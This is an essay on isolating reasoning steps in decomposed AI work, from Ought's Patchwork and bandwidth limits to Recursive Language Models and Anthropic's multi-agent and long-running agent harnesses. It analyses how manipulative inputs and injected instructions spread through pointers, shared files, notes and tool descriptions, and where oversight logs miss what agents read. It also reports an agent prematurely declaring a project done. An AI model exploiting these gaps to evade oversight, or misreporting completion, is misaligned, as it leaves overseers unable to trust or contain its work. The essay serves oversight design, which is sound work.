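One of the questions in Patchwork's documentation is:

```
is the list [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]] sorted?
```

Each outer pair of brackets holds one item and the rest of the list, and `[]` is the empty list. The workers could answer the question in many ways. In the following session, nobody who works on the main question sees a letter. The table leaves out the empty scratchpad and the link to the predecessor.

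| Step | Visible | Locked | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is the list `$1` sorted? | `$1`, the whole list | `unlock $1` |
| 2 | is the list `[$1: $2 $3]` sorted? | `$2`, the first item; `$3`, the rest | `ask does $2 come before the first item of $3?` |
| 3 | The same, and the first sub-question | `$2`, `$3`, `$a1`, `$w1` | `ask is the list $3 sorted?` |
| 4 | The same, and both sub-questions | `$2`, `$3`, `$a1`, `$w1`, `$a2`, `$w2` | `unlock $a1` |
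| 5 | The same, and the first answer, "yes" | `$2`, `$3`, `$w1`, `$a2`, `$w2` | `unlock $a2` |
| 6 | The same, and both answers, "yes" | `$2`, `$3`, `$w1`, `$w2` | `reply yes` |

At steps 2 and 3 the worker passes on `$2` and `$3` without opening them. The first sub-question goes to a new workspace, where the labels start again from 1: "does `$1` come before the first item of `$2`?" A worker there opens `$1` and finds "a". She opens `$2` and finds two more pointers, `$3` and `$4`. She opens `$3`, finds "b" and replies "yes". She does not open `$4`, which leads to "c" and "d".

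The second sub-question, "is the list `$1` sorted?", is worded exactly like the original, but `$1` now points to a list that begins with "b". The workers repeat the same six steps for this list, and then for the lists that begin with "c" and "d". When they compare "d" with what follows it, they find an empty list and reply "yes". The last list to check is also empty, so the worker who opens it replies "yes".

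The whole job takes nine questions, five about lists and four comparisons. No worker needs to see more than two letters. The five list questions look the same until a worker opens a pointer, so Patchwork can reuse a recorded action instead of asking a person again.

### Passing on an answer that doesn't exist yet

At step 3, the worker asks her second sub-question without waiting for the first answer. She can do this because Patchwork uses lazy evaluation. A label such as `$a1` exists as soon as someone asks the question, and a worker waits only if she unlocks the answer before it is ready.

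To multiply 351 by 5,019, the top worker could ask for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 one after another, then ask "what is `$a1` + `$a2` + `$a3`?" and reply with `$a4`, all without reading any of the results. How the other workers arrived at those numbers can't affect what she does, but she also can't notice if one of the numbers is absurd. Ought saw that workers would pass on a failure message unread in the same way, so someone might eventually be asked "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

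Patchwork tracks unfinished answers in a datastore, which lists the data that exists, the data still to come and the workspaces waiting for it. Every piece of data has an address. The store is content-addressed, so a worker who enters something already there gets the original's address instead of creating a second copy. If a pending answer matches existing data when it arrives, the datastore makes the pending address an alias for the existing data's address.

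All workspaces share this store, but a worker can unlock only the pointers that appear in her context, so sharing the store doesn't by itself let her read everyone's data. However, because the store deduplicates data, an interface that gave two pointers the same label whenever they led to the same address would let a worker tell that two unopened answers were identical. That may change what she does next, so anyone who copies this design should check how the interface assigns labels.

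### What pointers do to isolation

In Patchwork, any worker who holds a locked pointer can open it without further permission and read everything it leads to, directly or through other pointers. The worker who compared "a" with "b" could also have opened `$4` and read the rest of the list. If the list had a million elements, the same short question would have given her access to all of them. The time limit wouldn't prevent this, because she could ask others to read the list and report back.

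The declared inputs of a step therefore have to include everything the worker can reach from her pointers, even if she needs only a small part. The parent can reduce this set by opening `$3` herself, which gives her a pointer to "b" and a pointer to the remaining items. She can then ask "does `$2` come before `$4`?" without passing on the pointer to the remaining items. This takes one more step, but the worker who makes the comparison can reach only two letters.

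The links between workspaces are harder to contain. In the multiplication, the first sub-question should give the top worker only the answer 1,505,700, but `$w1` also links to the workspace that produced it. If a worker there wrote "5019 is probably a typo for 5091" in the scratchpad, the top worker can read it and change her mind about the whole problem, even though the answer is correct. From `$w1` she can open the workspaces below it, and from each of those, its predecessors. She can also reach old notes this way, because `scratch` replaces what the next worker sees but leaves the earlier version in the store.

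A new sub-question has no link to its parent, so by default workers can read down the tree and back in time, but not up or sideways. A parent can let new workers read sideways by putting `$w1` into her next question. Ought wanted this so that a worker who realises she asked the wrong question can ask a better one and include a pointer to the earlier work. The new workers can then reuse parts of that work, but they will also see any mistakes or instructions in it.

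Ought uses the name "reflection" for a proposed command that lets workers examine the entire tree of workspaces. Passing whole trees around is a weak form of this. In Ought's stronger version, a worker could also read the workspaces above her own. If she didn't know which unit her parent wanted, she could look up the reason for the question instead of asking. In the multiplication, the worker on 50 × 5019 could find the number 351 and read her siblings' notes. The steps would then be isolated only to the extent that workers chose not to look at other workspaces.

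Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a plan for a practical system, puts reflection third, after pointers and interaction with the outside world. Ought left the question of whether computations would need reflection before they were large enough to support it to be answered by experiments.

Reflection is more useful for oversight than for the workers' own tasks, and an overseer can have it without the workers having it too. An overseer who reads the whole tree after the workers have finished can't affect their steps. Isolation is weakened only if the overseer's findings reach workers who are still busy, or if the workers get the same access.

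In Patchwork, however, that overseer couldn't tell from the workspaces which pointers a worker had unlocked. Patchwork treats the set of open pointers as part of a context, which is only a view of a workspace, and the links connect workspaces, not contexts. If the worker who compares "a" and "b" also read "c" and "d" before replying "yes", her workspace would look the same as if she had never opened them. The record shows what she asked, wrote and answered, but not what she read. This omission matters because anyone who holds a pointer can open it.

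Ought thought that recovering these actions would probably require storing the history of contexts and making it available through a pointer. For an audit, a log would be simpler and might be enough. The scheduler carries out every action, so it could record each unlock. Such a log would fit easily in Patchwork's successor, Affable, which keeps all its state in a database that other programs can read, partly to help with diagnosis.

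Even a complete log would not record what people remember. Patchwork's design relies on the assumption that a worker is a pure function, meaning that she always responds to the same context with the same action. Someone who has just worked on another branch of the tree may respond differently because she remembers it. A fresh call to a language model fits the assumption better, although its replies can still vary by chance.

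### Recursive Language Models

Language models run into the same problem with long inputs as people with 15 minutes. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, solved it in much the same way. A Recursive Language Model, or RLM, is an ordinary language model inside a program that keeps the user's prompt out of the model's context. The program puts the prompt into a variable in a REPL, an interactive Python session that keeps its variables from one command to the next. It then works as follows:

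1. Tell the model how long the prompt is, how it begins and how to access parts of it.
2. Let the model write code, and run the code in the session.
3. Show the model the beginning of anything the code printed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the code sets a variable for the final answer.

The root, the model that writes the code, can use a loop to cut the prompt into pieces and send each piece to another model call. A model that had to write out every sub-call in words could delegate only a few tasks, but a three-line loop can start thousands of calls and keep all their answers in variables, without the root having to read any of them.

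Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. CodeQA consists of questions about collections of source code. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to combine facts from 1,000 documents with a total of 6 to 11 million tokens, far beyond GPT-5's limit of 272,000. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every line of a text and add up the results, and OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of users whose entries meet certain conditions. The scores are out of 100:

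| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising whenever the context fills up | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| The coding agent OpenCode, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with three levels of sub-calls | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

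On the first two tasks, most of the gain comes from keeping the prompt outside the context. OpenCode, which just has the prompt in a file, does slightly better on them than the RLM. Sub-calls matter when the answer depends on nearly every line, because code alone has to rely on keywords instead of the meaning of a sentence. More levels of sub-calls don't always help. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the OOLONG score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. That model often made syntax errors, and with more levels its sub-calls made them too.

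The average BrowseComp-Plus question cost $0.99, less than the estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for GPT-5-mini just to read all the documents. But some runs cost far more, and Zhang and colleagues left the risk of exploding sub-call costs to future work.

### What the sub-calls share

RLMs have two kinds of sub-call. The simple kind, `llm_query`, sends one string to a model and returns one string. The model can't see the session's variables, so it has no pointers to follow. This is stricter than Patchwork, where a worker who receives a pointer can follow it as far as she likes. In an RLM, only the root has the pointer, and its code turns the pointer into text before the call begins. The text can be around 500,000 characters long, but the call gets nothing else. Logging the input strings therefore gives a complete record of what each simple sub-call read.

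The other kind, `rlm_query`, starts a new RLM with its own session for tasks that need several steps. The child gets a piece of text and a question, and stores its intermediate results in its own variables. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) described a similar design a year earlier, in which a child session shares no variables with its parent and only arguments and an answer pass between them. Sessions with separate variables can still share files. Zhang and colleagues left sandboxed sessions to future work, and two ordinary Python sessions on one computer can usually read and write the same disk.

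The state that sub-calls share is therefore mostly in the root's variables, and it reaches them only if the root's code puts it into their prompts. These two programs send the same parts of a text to sub-calls:

```
# Separate: no call sees another call's answer
answers = [llm_query(question + part) for part in parts]

# Chained: each call sees the notes so far
notes = ""
for part in parts:
    notes = llm_query(question + notes + part)
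```

In the first program, an injected instruction in the seventh part can corrupt the seventh answer and whatever later uses it. In the second program, it can affect every call from the seventh on. Zhang and colleagues' instructions to the root include examples of both. In one, the code asks the same question about each part of a text and then combines the answers. In another, the call on the last section of a book also receives the notes from the earlier sections. Since the root writes its program during the task, nobody can tell from the design alone whether the sub-calls in a given run will be isolated from each other.

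Isolating reasoning steps may also improve the results. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM. When Zhang and colleagues told the root to give each sub-call a self-contained question, with only the earlier results it needed, the RLM's score rose to 65.6%. Similar advice lowered the score of the model alone, without the REPL, to 28.6%. The root's instructions also included verifying every answer before using it, so the RLM's improvement can't be attributed to isolation alone.

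The same advice also covered the root's own shared state. The root was to keep two variables, one for the plan and one for verified answers, and not to rely on anything else left over from earlier turns. This precaution is sensible because the root, unlike a bounded worker, lasts for the whole task and still has access to everything its earlier code stored. The version in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) even has a command that lists every variable in the session.

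### Newer versions

Several systems from 2026 keep the basic design but change what passes between the steps. The model in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is the strictest. It works on a stack of separate texts called frames and reads only the top one. When it finishes a sub-problem, it returns only the answer to the frame below. The agent in *Recursa* (2026) keeps search results in variables and shows the model only selected excerpts. For example, one piece of code searches for contracts that might contain a certain clause, and a second checks the stored contracts for it. Storing the results avoids repeating the search if the second step fails, but it also leaves any bad document from the first step available to later ones.

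*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains models to delegate and lets a child agent return an object instead of text. The parent can store the object, change it or pass it to the next child, much like a Patchwork worker who passes on `$a1`. This creates a risk that Patchwork avoided, because many Python objects can change after they are passed on. Unless the system copies such an object first, two children that receive it could affect each other by changing it.

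*Harness as a Language* (2026) comes closest to reflection. Everything the model has seen, including the session history, is a variable that its code can use. The model can search its own history or send all of it to a sub-agent. Earlier RLMs could not do this because they showed the history to the model only as messages. A sub-agent that receives the full history is no more isolated than a worker that can read the whole tree.

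Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code also delegate to child agents. *Spine* (2026) describes the usual pattern in recursive systems, in which each child has its own context and returns its result to the parent. The subagents in *Prime Agent* (2026) also have separate contexts, histories and Python sessions. When the parent starts a subagent, it immediately gets a handle, which works like the label of an unfinished answer in Patchwork, and can continue with other work. But the handle refers to an agent that keeps its history, and the parent can use it to send further questions, even after a restart. Agents also send each other results as direct messages, so a log of the questions that started the subagents would no longer show everything each one had read.

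## Limiting how much each step may read and write

Pointers let workers pass on text they haven't read, but eventually a worker has to open one. A designer can limit the bandwidth of that step, meaning how much the worker reads and writes in it. A tight limit leaves less room both for text that manipulates the worker and for information the worker needs.

### High and low bandwidth

Iterated distillation and amplification is Christiano's plan for training AI in rounds. In each round, a person answers hard questions with help from AI assistants, developers train a model to reproduce what the whole group did, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two kinds of worker that readers of Christiano's work tended to confuse.

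A high-bandwidth worker has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as she can in that time. A low-bandwidth worker can only receive inputs from a finite set, and this applies to both her question and the answers she gets back. She can pass on anything larger by pointer, without looking at it.

Christiano preferred low bandwidth because of what he called attacks, which are inputs that make a well-meaning worker sabotage the work, perhaps through a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail. A corrupted worker can copy the attack into her answers and sub-questions and so corrupt others. The more copies of a worker there are on a problem, the more likely it is that one of them meets such an input by chance, and an outsider can also plant one. Asking ten copies instead of one doesn't help if all ten react in the same way. But low bandwidth reduces the number of possible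 inputs, and if that number is small enough, people can search them for attacks before they build anything.

According to Saunders, Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Christiano estimated that a person testing one input every 30 seconds could test about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could test 2 million. He also expected a deliberate search to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing. If the factor is 50, ten people searching for a year would find as many attacks as 10⁸ random tests. A machine testing a billion inputs per second would need about 30 trillion years to test 10³⁰.

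A worker with so few possible inputs could be replaced by a table that lists her response to each one. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could do it. The workers who added 1 to 1011 could be replaced by a table with a handful of rows, so the idea is sound in principle, but nobody has written a table for questions such as what a user wants.

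### How many bits 400 characters hold

A choice among *N* equally likely inputs carries log₂ *N* bits, so Christiano's two figures come to about 27 and 100 bits. In Saunders's conversion, that is 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters. After its first experiments, Ought came to favour limits on characters, and gave 400 characters in and out of each workspace as an example. With 26 letters and a space, that allows:

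400 × log₂ 27 ≈ 1,900 bits

Ordinary English is far more predictable. At Saunders's rate of about 2.6 bits per word, 400 characters carry a little under 200 bits, and by the common rule of thumb of one bit per character, they carry 400.

| What the worker may read | Bits | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's "probably safe" set | 27 | 10⁸ |
| Christiano's "probably unsafe" set | 100 | 10³⁰ |
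| 400 characters of ordinary English | 200–400 | 10⁶⁰–10¹²⁰ |
| 400 arbitrary letters and spaces | 1,900 | 10⁵⁷² |
| 15 minutes of English at 250 words a minute | 10,000 | 10³⁰⁰⁰ |

A 400-character limit is much tighter than 15 minutes of reading, but still well above the level at which Christiano thought attacks were likely. The figure for arbitrary text matters more for security, because an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary sentences.

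Christiano's own measure of complexity was based on probability rather than a count of characters. He imagined a person who picks questions in many harmless ways, and defined the complexity of a question *Q* as −log *µ*(*Q*), where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that this person picks it. A long but common question can therefore be simpler than a short, bizarre one. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then one of the *N* sub-questions that arise in answering it. A sub-question is then simpler than its parent as long as nobody who sees it could guess the parent with a probability above 1/(2*N*). With 16 sub-questions per question, each must omit about five bits of information about its parent.

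"When did [a] happen?" passes this test easily, since it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu. The same property helps with isolation, because a worker who can't tell what the parent question was has less information that could bias the answer. Christiano doubted that this was the right definition, and nobody can compute *µ* for a real system, so builders will probably have to set limits in characters or tokens.

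### Processing text that nobody reads whole

Christiano proposed meta-execution as a way for low-bandwidth workers to handle long inputs. Each worker sees a small piece or a description with pointers in it, and none sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning.

Suppose a worker fails badly whenever she reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, she would instead get a message such as "the sentence with list of words [x]". Other workers look at the individual words and answer questions about them, and the group gradually works out that the sentence means somebody is not doing something. The group may understand the sentence without any worker seeing the three words together. An attacker would have to get the workers to produce the phrase themselves, which should be harder.

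An argument that is more convincing than it should be is a bigger problem, because somebody must eventually judge whether its conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that workers could judge it in the abstract, step by step. He later added a note that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own. Builders therefore shouldn't assume that cutting inputs into small pieces is enough to make the group harder to attack than its members.

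Harmless pieces can also be harmful in combination. Saunders gives the example of splitting "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Both questions are short and neither is an attack, but the resulting action is optimised for an approximate model of the user, which may be wrong.

### How a shared file defeats the limit

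Suppose each worker may read and write 20 letters or spaces, about 95 bits, and all workers can open one shared file. Twenty workers each copy 20 characters from a web page into it, as their instructions require. None of them reads enough to be affected, but the file now holds a 400-character argument. What a later worker can read depends on what the limit counts:

- If it counts only questions and answers, she can open the file and read all 400 characters.
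- If it counts each read separately, she can open 20 characters at a time. In a system like Patchwork, where opened text stays visible, she has the whole argument in front of her after 20 reads.
- If it counts everything she sees from start to finish, she has to stop after 20 characters.

Only the last rule keeps her within the set of inputs that somebody might have checked. The number of possible combinations grows quickly even when each read is small. Two inputs from a set of 10⁸ make 10¹⁶ combinations, and four make 10³², which is more than Christiano's upper figure. With people, the count also has to include what they remember. Someone who reads 20 characters in each of 20 workspaces has read 400 characters.

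The strict rule still doesn't limit how much the steps can pass along in total. A thousand steps that each write 95 bits can store 95,000 bits, or about 36,000 words of English at Saunders's rate. That is ample room for a plan, which later workers can follow a few letters at a time. An eight-character instruction such as "round up" can also break a step's isolation without exceeding any limit. Builders therefore need to restrict both the amount and the source of what a worker reads.

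### Reading comprehension in 90 seconds

People have tried working under similar limits, though never at 27 or 100 bits. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, its app for question trees. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. They spent about 50 person-hours in total, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each participant saw one workspace at a time and, in all but the last session, had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace.

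On these questions, the groups were between 6 and 24 times slower than one person working alone, or even slower. They finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

Time limits forced people to split up the work, but they also made people frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought therefore turned to character limits, which let a worker think about a short text for as long as she likes.

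The sessions provide little evidence of how much is lost by isolating participants. Ought wanted a mostly stable group that could build up expertise, so the same people came back and discussed strategy in a chat during the session. Time and character limits don't stop people from remembering other workspaces. The sessions also didn't include the comparison Ought (2018) had planned between truly isolated participants and one person who does the whole breakdown alone.

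To save time, Ought then added "oracles", participants with full background information and no budget limit, to answer the sub-questions from which it would learn the least about decomposition. An oracle's answer can depend on anything in the text, so a tree with oracles shows whether the remaining steps can be done in isolation, but not whether the whole task can.

### Ten minutes and a shared document

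Ought took the opposite approach in Relay, where participants solved only four of 40 puzzles. It limited each turn to ten minutes but put almost no limit on the notes.

Long notes took time to read. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending all ten minutes trying to understand the problem and the earlier attempts. Work went better when the notes included a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the whole puzzle. A good handover in Relay therefore resembled a good sub-question in Mosaic.

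Shared code also preserved mistakes. The longest chain, on a puzzle about numbers whose neighbouring digits differ by one, had 41 participants. One wrong line stayed in the program until the last participant and probably contributed to their failure. The code was too long and complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

Ought estimated that these puzzles would have taken one participant working alone 20 to 90 minutes, but it never made a rigorous comparison. Most participants worked on only a few puzzles, so nobody can tell how much of the failure was due to the time limit and how much to inexperience or the choice of puzzles.

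### Judges who can't read the text

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in small steps and asked them to judge answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that producing any interesting answer had required enormous trees, and that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide between two answers to a question about a music review, but could read at most 650 characters and so never the whole review. Two experts had read it, one honest and one trying to make a wrong answer sound plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions, and neither expert could lie about what the review said or where. Each question went to a new judge, who again chose between an honest and a malicious answer, and so on until a judge decided without asking anything.

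The trees still became too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments from 42 sub-questions, and after more than two months the top question had no answer. Each person averaged almost nine assignments in this one tree, so by the end at least some must have known far more than 650 characters of context. Ought responded with a version in which the experts agree to explore only one branch and concede the rest. By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges reliably pick the honest answer.

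### One step of an argument at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), had a fixed structure and published data. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it and supported the claim with an argument. The claim had to be clearly true or clearly false, with a probability of at least 90% either way. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step of the argument. A judge saw one step, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely the claim was given the evidence shown.

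Every claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal, the same 400-character total that Ought had suggested for Mosaic. At depth 2, the claim rested on smaller claims, each with its own quotes, and different judges could assess each step. The system accepted a claim as true only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, with at least four people judging each step.

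| Depth | Accuracy | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 8% | 100% |
| 1 | 65% | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 69% | 42% | 91% |

Depth 0 was no better than guessing. Its perfect score in the last column comes from accepting only two claims. Seeing some evidence helped, but the published counts don't show that more steps help further. Depth 1 was right on 33 of 51 arguments, and depth 2 on 34 of 49.

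Even these modest scores probably overstate performance. Ought chose how to combine the judgments after seeing them, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. Three other settings gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Ought's staff wrote the claims and had instructions to choose ones that suited depth 2. Some judges at depth 2 were also allowed up to 600 characters of text instead of 400, but still did not do clearly better.

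Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, which Ought called information contamination. Ought avoided such assignments where it could, asked people whether they had been contaminated, and discarded their judgments if they said yes. No one saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version. These precautions were stricter than those in the Mosaic sessions, but the self-reports rely on people noticing when a memory has influenced them. Under the definition of step isolation, a remembered quote is an undeclared input even if the judge is unaware of it. A pool of participants large enough that nobody works on the same argument twice would remove the problem.

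### What gets lost below the limit

The mistakes in the 2020 study show what kind of evidence a small window leaves out. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the activists were "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which made them sound like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and the review mentions that one is a college graduate. But the second expert couldn't fit such scattered hints into 200 characters. For some claims, Ought found that 300 characters would have been enough. For others, the evidence was spread over a review of about 5,000 characters, and no single passage could replace it.

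Ought hoped that larger trees would help, and they might when someone can put the missing context into words. But some knowledge is hard to explain. For example, a person can translate a sentence well without being able to say how, and a worker who sees only two words of the sentence can't use that skill. Christiano accepted that translation would get worse, and that after enough splitting, a group of workers might only be able to recommend a dictionary. He hoped the group could still safely use outside help, such as human translators.

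Christiano was more optimistic about pictures. Saunders reports that he had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. A debater might support "it's a cat" with claims about its ears, then about lines and angles, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. Three rounds are not much evidence, and they concerned categories that people can describe. Low-bandwidth workers don't reason as people do, so someone has to work out the reasoning explicitly first, and this made Saunders more nervous about the whole plan.

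Shared notes can make up for some of what a short step loses, at least when the notes are long. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the program keeps only the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the reasoning and the last 4,000 or so, and the model continues from those. With 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total, the model did at least as well as one trained to keep all its reasoning in view. Unlike Relay's participants, this model had practice writing notes for the next chunk, because training rewarded it only when the whole chain led to a right answer.

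The purpose was to save computing power. 4,000 tokens of English contain roughly 8,000 bits, about 80 times Christiano's upper figure, and no one could check every possible note that fits in that space. AI agents that leave files for their successors usually have even fewer restrictions.

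## Letting agents share files and notes across sessions

AI agents now work through long projects much as Relay's participants were supposed to. Several days of work don't fit into a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, so the agent works in sessions. It starts each session with an empty context and learns about earlier sessions from files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares this to engineers working in shifts who arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

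### One agent, restarted many times

Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5, running in a simple loop, to build a copy of the claude.ai chat site from a short prompt. Claude failed in two ways. Early in the project, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spend much of its time getting the app to work again. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see how much already worked, and declare the job done. Both failures happened because the files didn't describe the half-built feature or list what was still missing.

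Anthropic filled the gaps by changing the harness, the program that starts the model and carries out its commands. It now works like this:

1. A first session expands the prompt into a list of features (over 200 for the chat site), each with steps for testing it and all marked as failing. It also writes a setup script and a progress file, and saves everything in a Git repository, which records every change to the files.
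2. A new session starts with an empty context and reads the progress file and the Git history.
3. It works on one feature and marks it as passing if the test succeeds.
4. It tidies the code, updates the progress file, saves its changes and ends. The harness then returns to step 2.

The feature list is in JSON, a strict data format. Anthropic's team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it, according to the developer conference organizer AI Engineer (2026). That makes damage rarer, but any session can still change the list.

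To see how knowledge moves through these files, suppose session 7 discovers that the login test fails unless the database has been reset. It writes:

```
Session 7: login test fails on an old database.
Added a reset to init.sh.
```

Session 8 gets session 7's findings by reading this. By session 30, another session may have shortened the progress file and deleted the note, but the setup script still resets the database. Session 30 runs the script and passes the login test, so the discovery affects its work even though it has never read about the problem.

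Errors spread in the same way. If session 12 marks a broken feature as passing, later sessions will probably skip it, so one wrong change from "false" to "true" can affect the rest of the project.

This arrangement mostly keeps one benefit of isolation, the overseer's ability to inspect what influences a session. Git shows who changed each line and when, although it doesn't show which files a session opened. The arrangement deliberately gives up the limit on long plans, since the files exist to carry a plan from one session to the next. It does little to contain a corrupted session, because every later session reads the files the corrupted one wrote. Git can restore an earlier version, but only after somebody notices the problem.

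### Subagents that write to common files

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on sources and clear task boundaries. Each subagent searches in its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent can start more subagents if something is missing. At the end, a citation agent matches the claims to their sources.

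So far this is a small question tree, in which the subagents can't coordinate with each other and the lead agent can't steer them while they work. But Anthropic also recommends letting subagents save long results, such as code or reports, in an external store and return only a reference. This keeps details from getting lost as agents retell them, and it saves the tokens needed to copy long texts.

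Anthropic's test questions included a request for all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Suppose a subagent finds that one director resigned last week and that the company's website is out of date. It saves this in a file and returns the file's location. The lead agent passes the location to the citation agent without opening the file. The citation agent then reads about the resignation, which the user didn't know about and which was never in the lead agent's context.

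This resembles passing a pointer in Patchwork, but an agent with access to an ordinary folder can usually list and open everything in it, even without a reference. A subagent that starts later and works on a different company could therefore find the same file. Builders can prevent this by giving each subagent a separate folder and letting other agents open only the files whose references they receive.

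As with pointers, the risk from injected instructions passes to whichever agent opens the file. That agent reads the instructions word for word, whereas a summary might have left them out.

Once agents share files, isolation mainly limits how long a subagent can pursue a plan, because the subagent stops after returning its result. The lead agent has no such limit, and a subagent can still leave a plan in a file. To inspect what influences each agent, an overseer has to log the files as well as the messages. Containment depends almost entirely on which agents are allowed to open which files.

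In Anthropic's internal research test, the system, with Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. But agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may come from using nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, rather than from keeping the contexts separate. Anthropic itself gives token use as the main reason such systems work.

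Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system started 50 subagents for simple questions and let agents distract each other with too many updates. Too little sharing also caused problems. When the lead agent asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. None of them could see the overlap. Anthropic responded by writing more detailed task descriptions, which reduce duplication without letting subagents read each other's work.

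Tool descriptions in the same system also act as a longer-lasting form of shared memory. Agents read these short descriptions to decide which tools to use and how to use them. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to help other agents avoid the same mistakes. Later agents with the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, without any contact with the testing agent. A mistake or malicious instruction in a tool description would also reach later agents, whatever their task, even if they started with an empty context.

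### Sixteen agents on one repository

In early 2026, Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, tried an arrangement with no lead agent. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave 16 agents the job of writing a C compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. Each agent repeats these steps:

1. Start in a fresh container, a separate environment on the computer, and copy the shared repository into it.
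2. Claim a task by adding a small text file to the folder `current_tasks`. If two agents claim the same task, Git makes the second one choose another.
3. Do the work, merge in the changes other agents have made, and upload the result.
4. Delete the claim and end. The harness starts a new session in a new container.

Nobody assigns tasks, and most agents take the next obvious problem. Carlini added no other way for the agents to communicate. The setup is close to what computer scientists call a blackboard system, a design that goes back to speech-recognition programs of the 1970s. The workers in such a system watch a common store and add to it whenever they can, rather than sending each other messages.

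Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 to write a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of the cases in most compiler test suites. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed it and thought it looked like a competent textbook implementation. But the programs the compiler produced were slow, and it relied on the established compiler GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors.

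The arrangement worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. The agents could work in parallel again because each saw different bugs in different files, though some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together.

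A fact can spread through this repository without any agent reading about it. On Linux, C compilers normally treat the data type `char` as unsigned for ARM processors and signed for x86. Suppose one agent discovers that the new compiler treats `char` as signed on ARM. It corrects the code, adds a line to its notes and uploads both. Another agent, working with the database program Redis, has to merge in the latest changes before it can upload its own. When it next tests Redis on ARM, the program behaves differently, and the agent may never open the notes or learn why.

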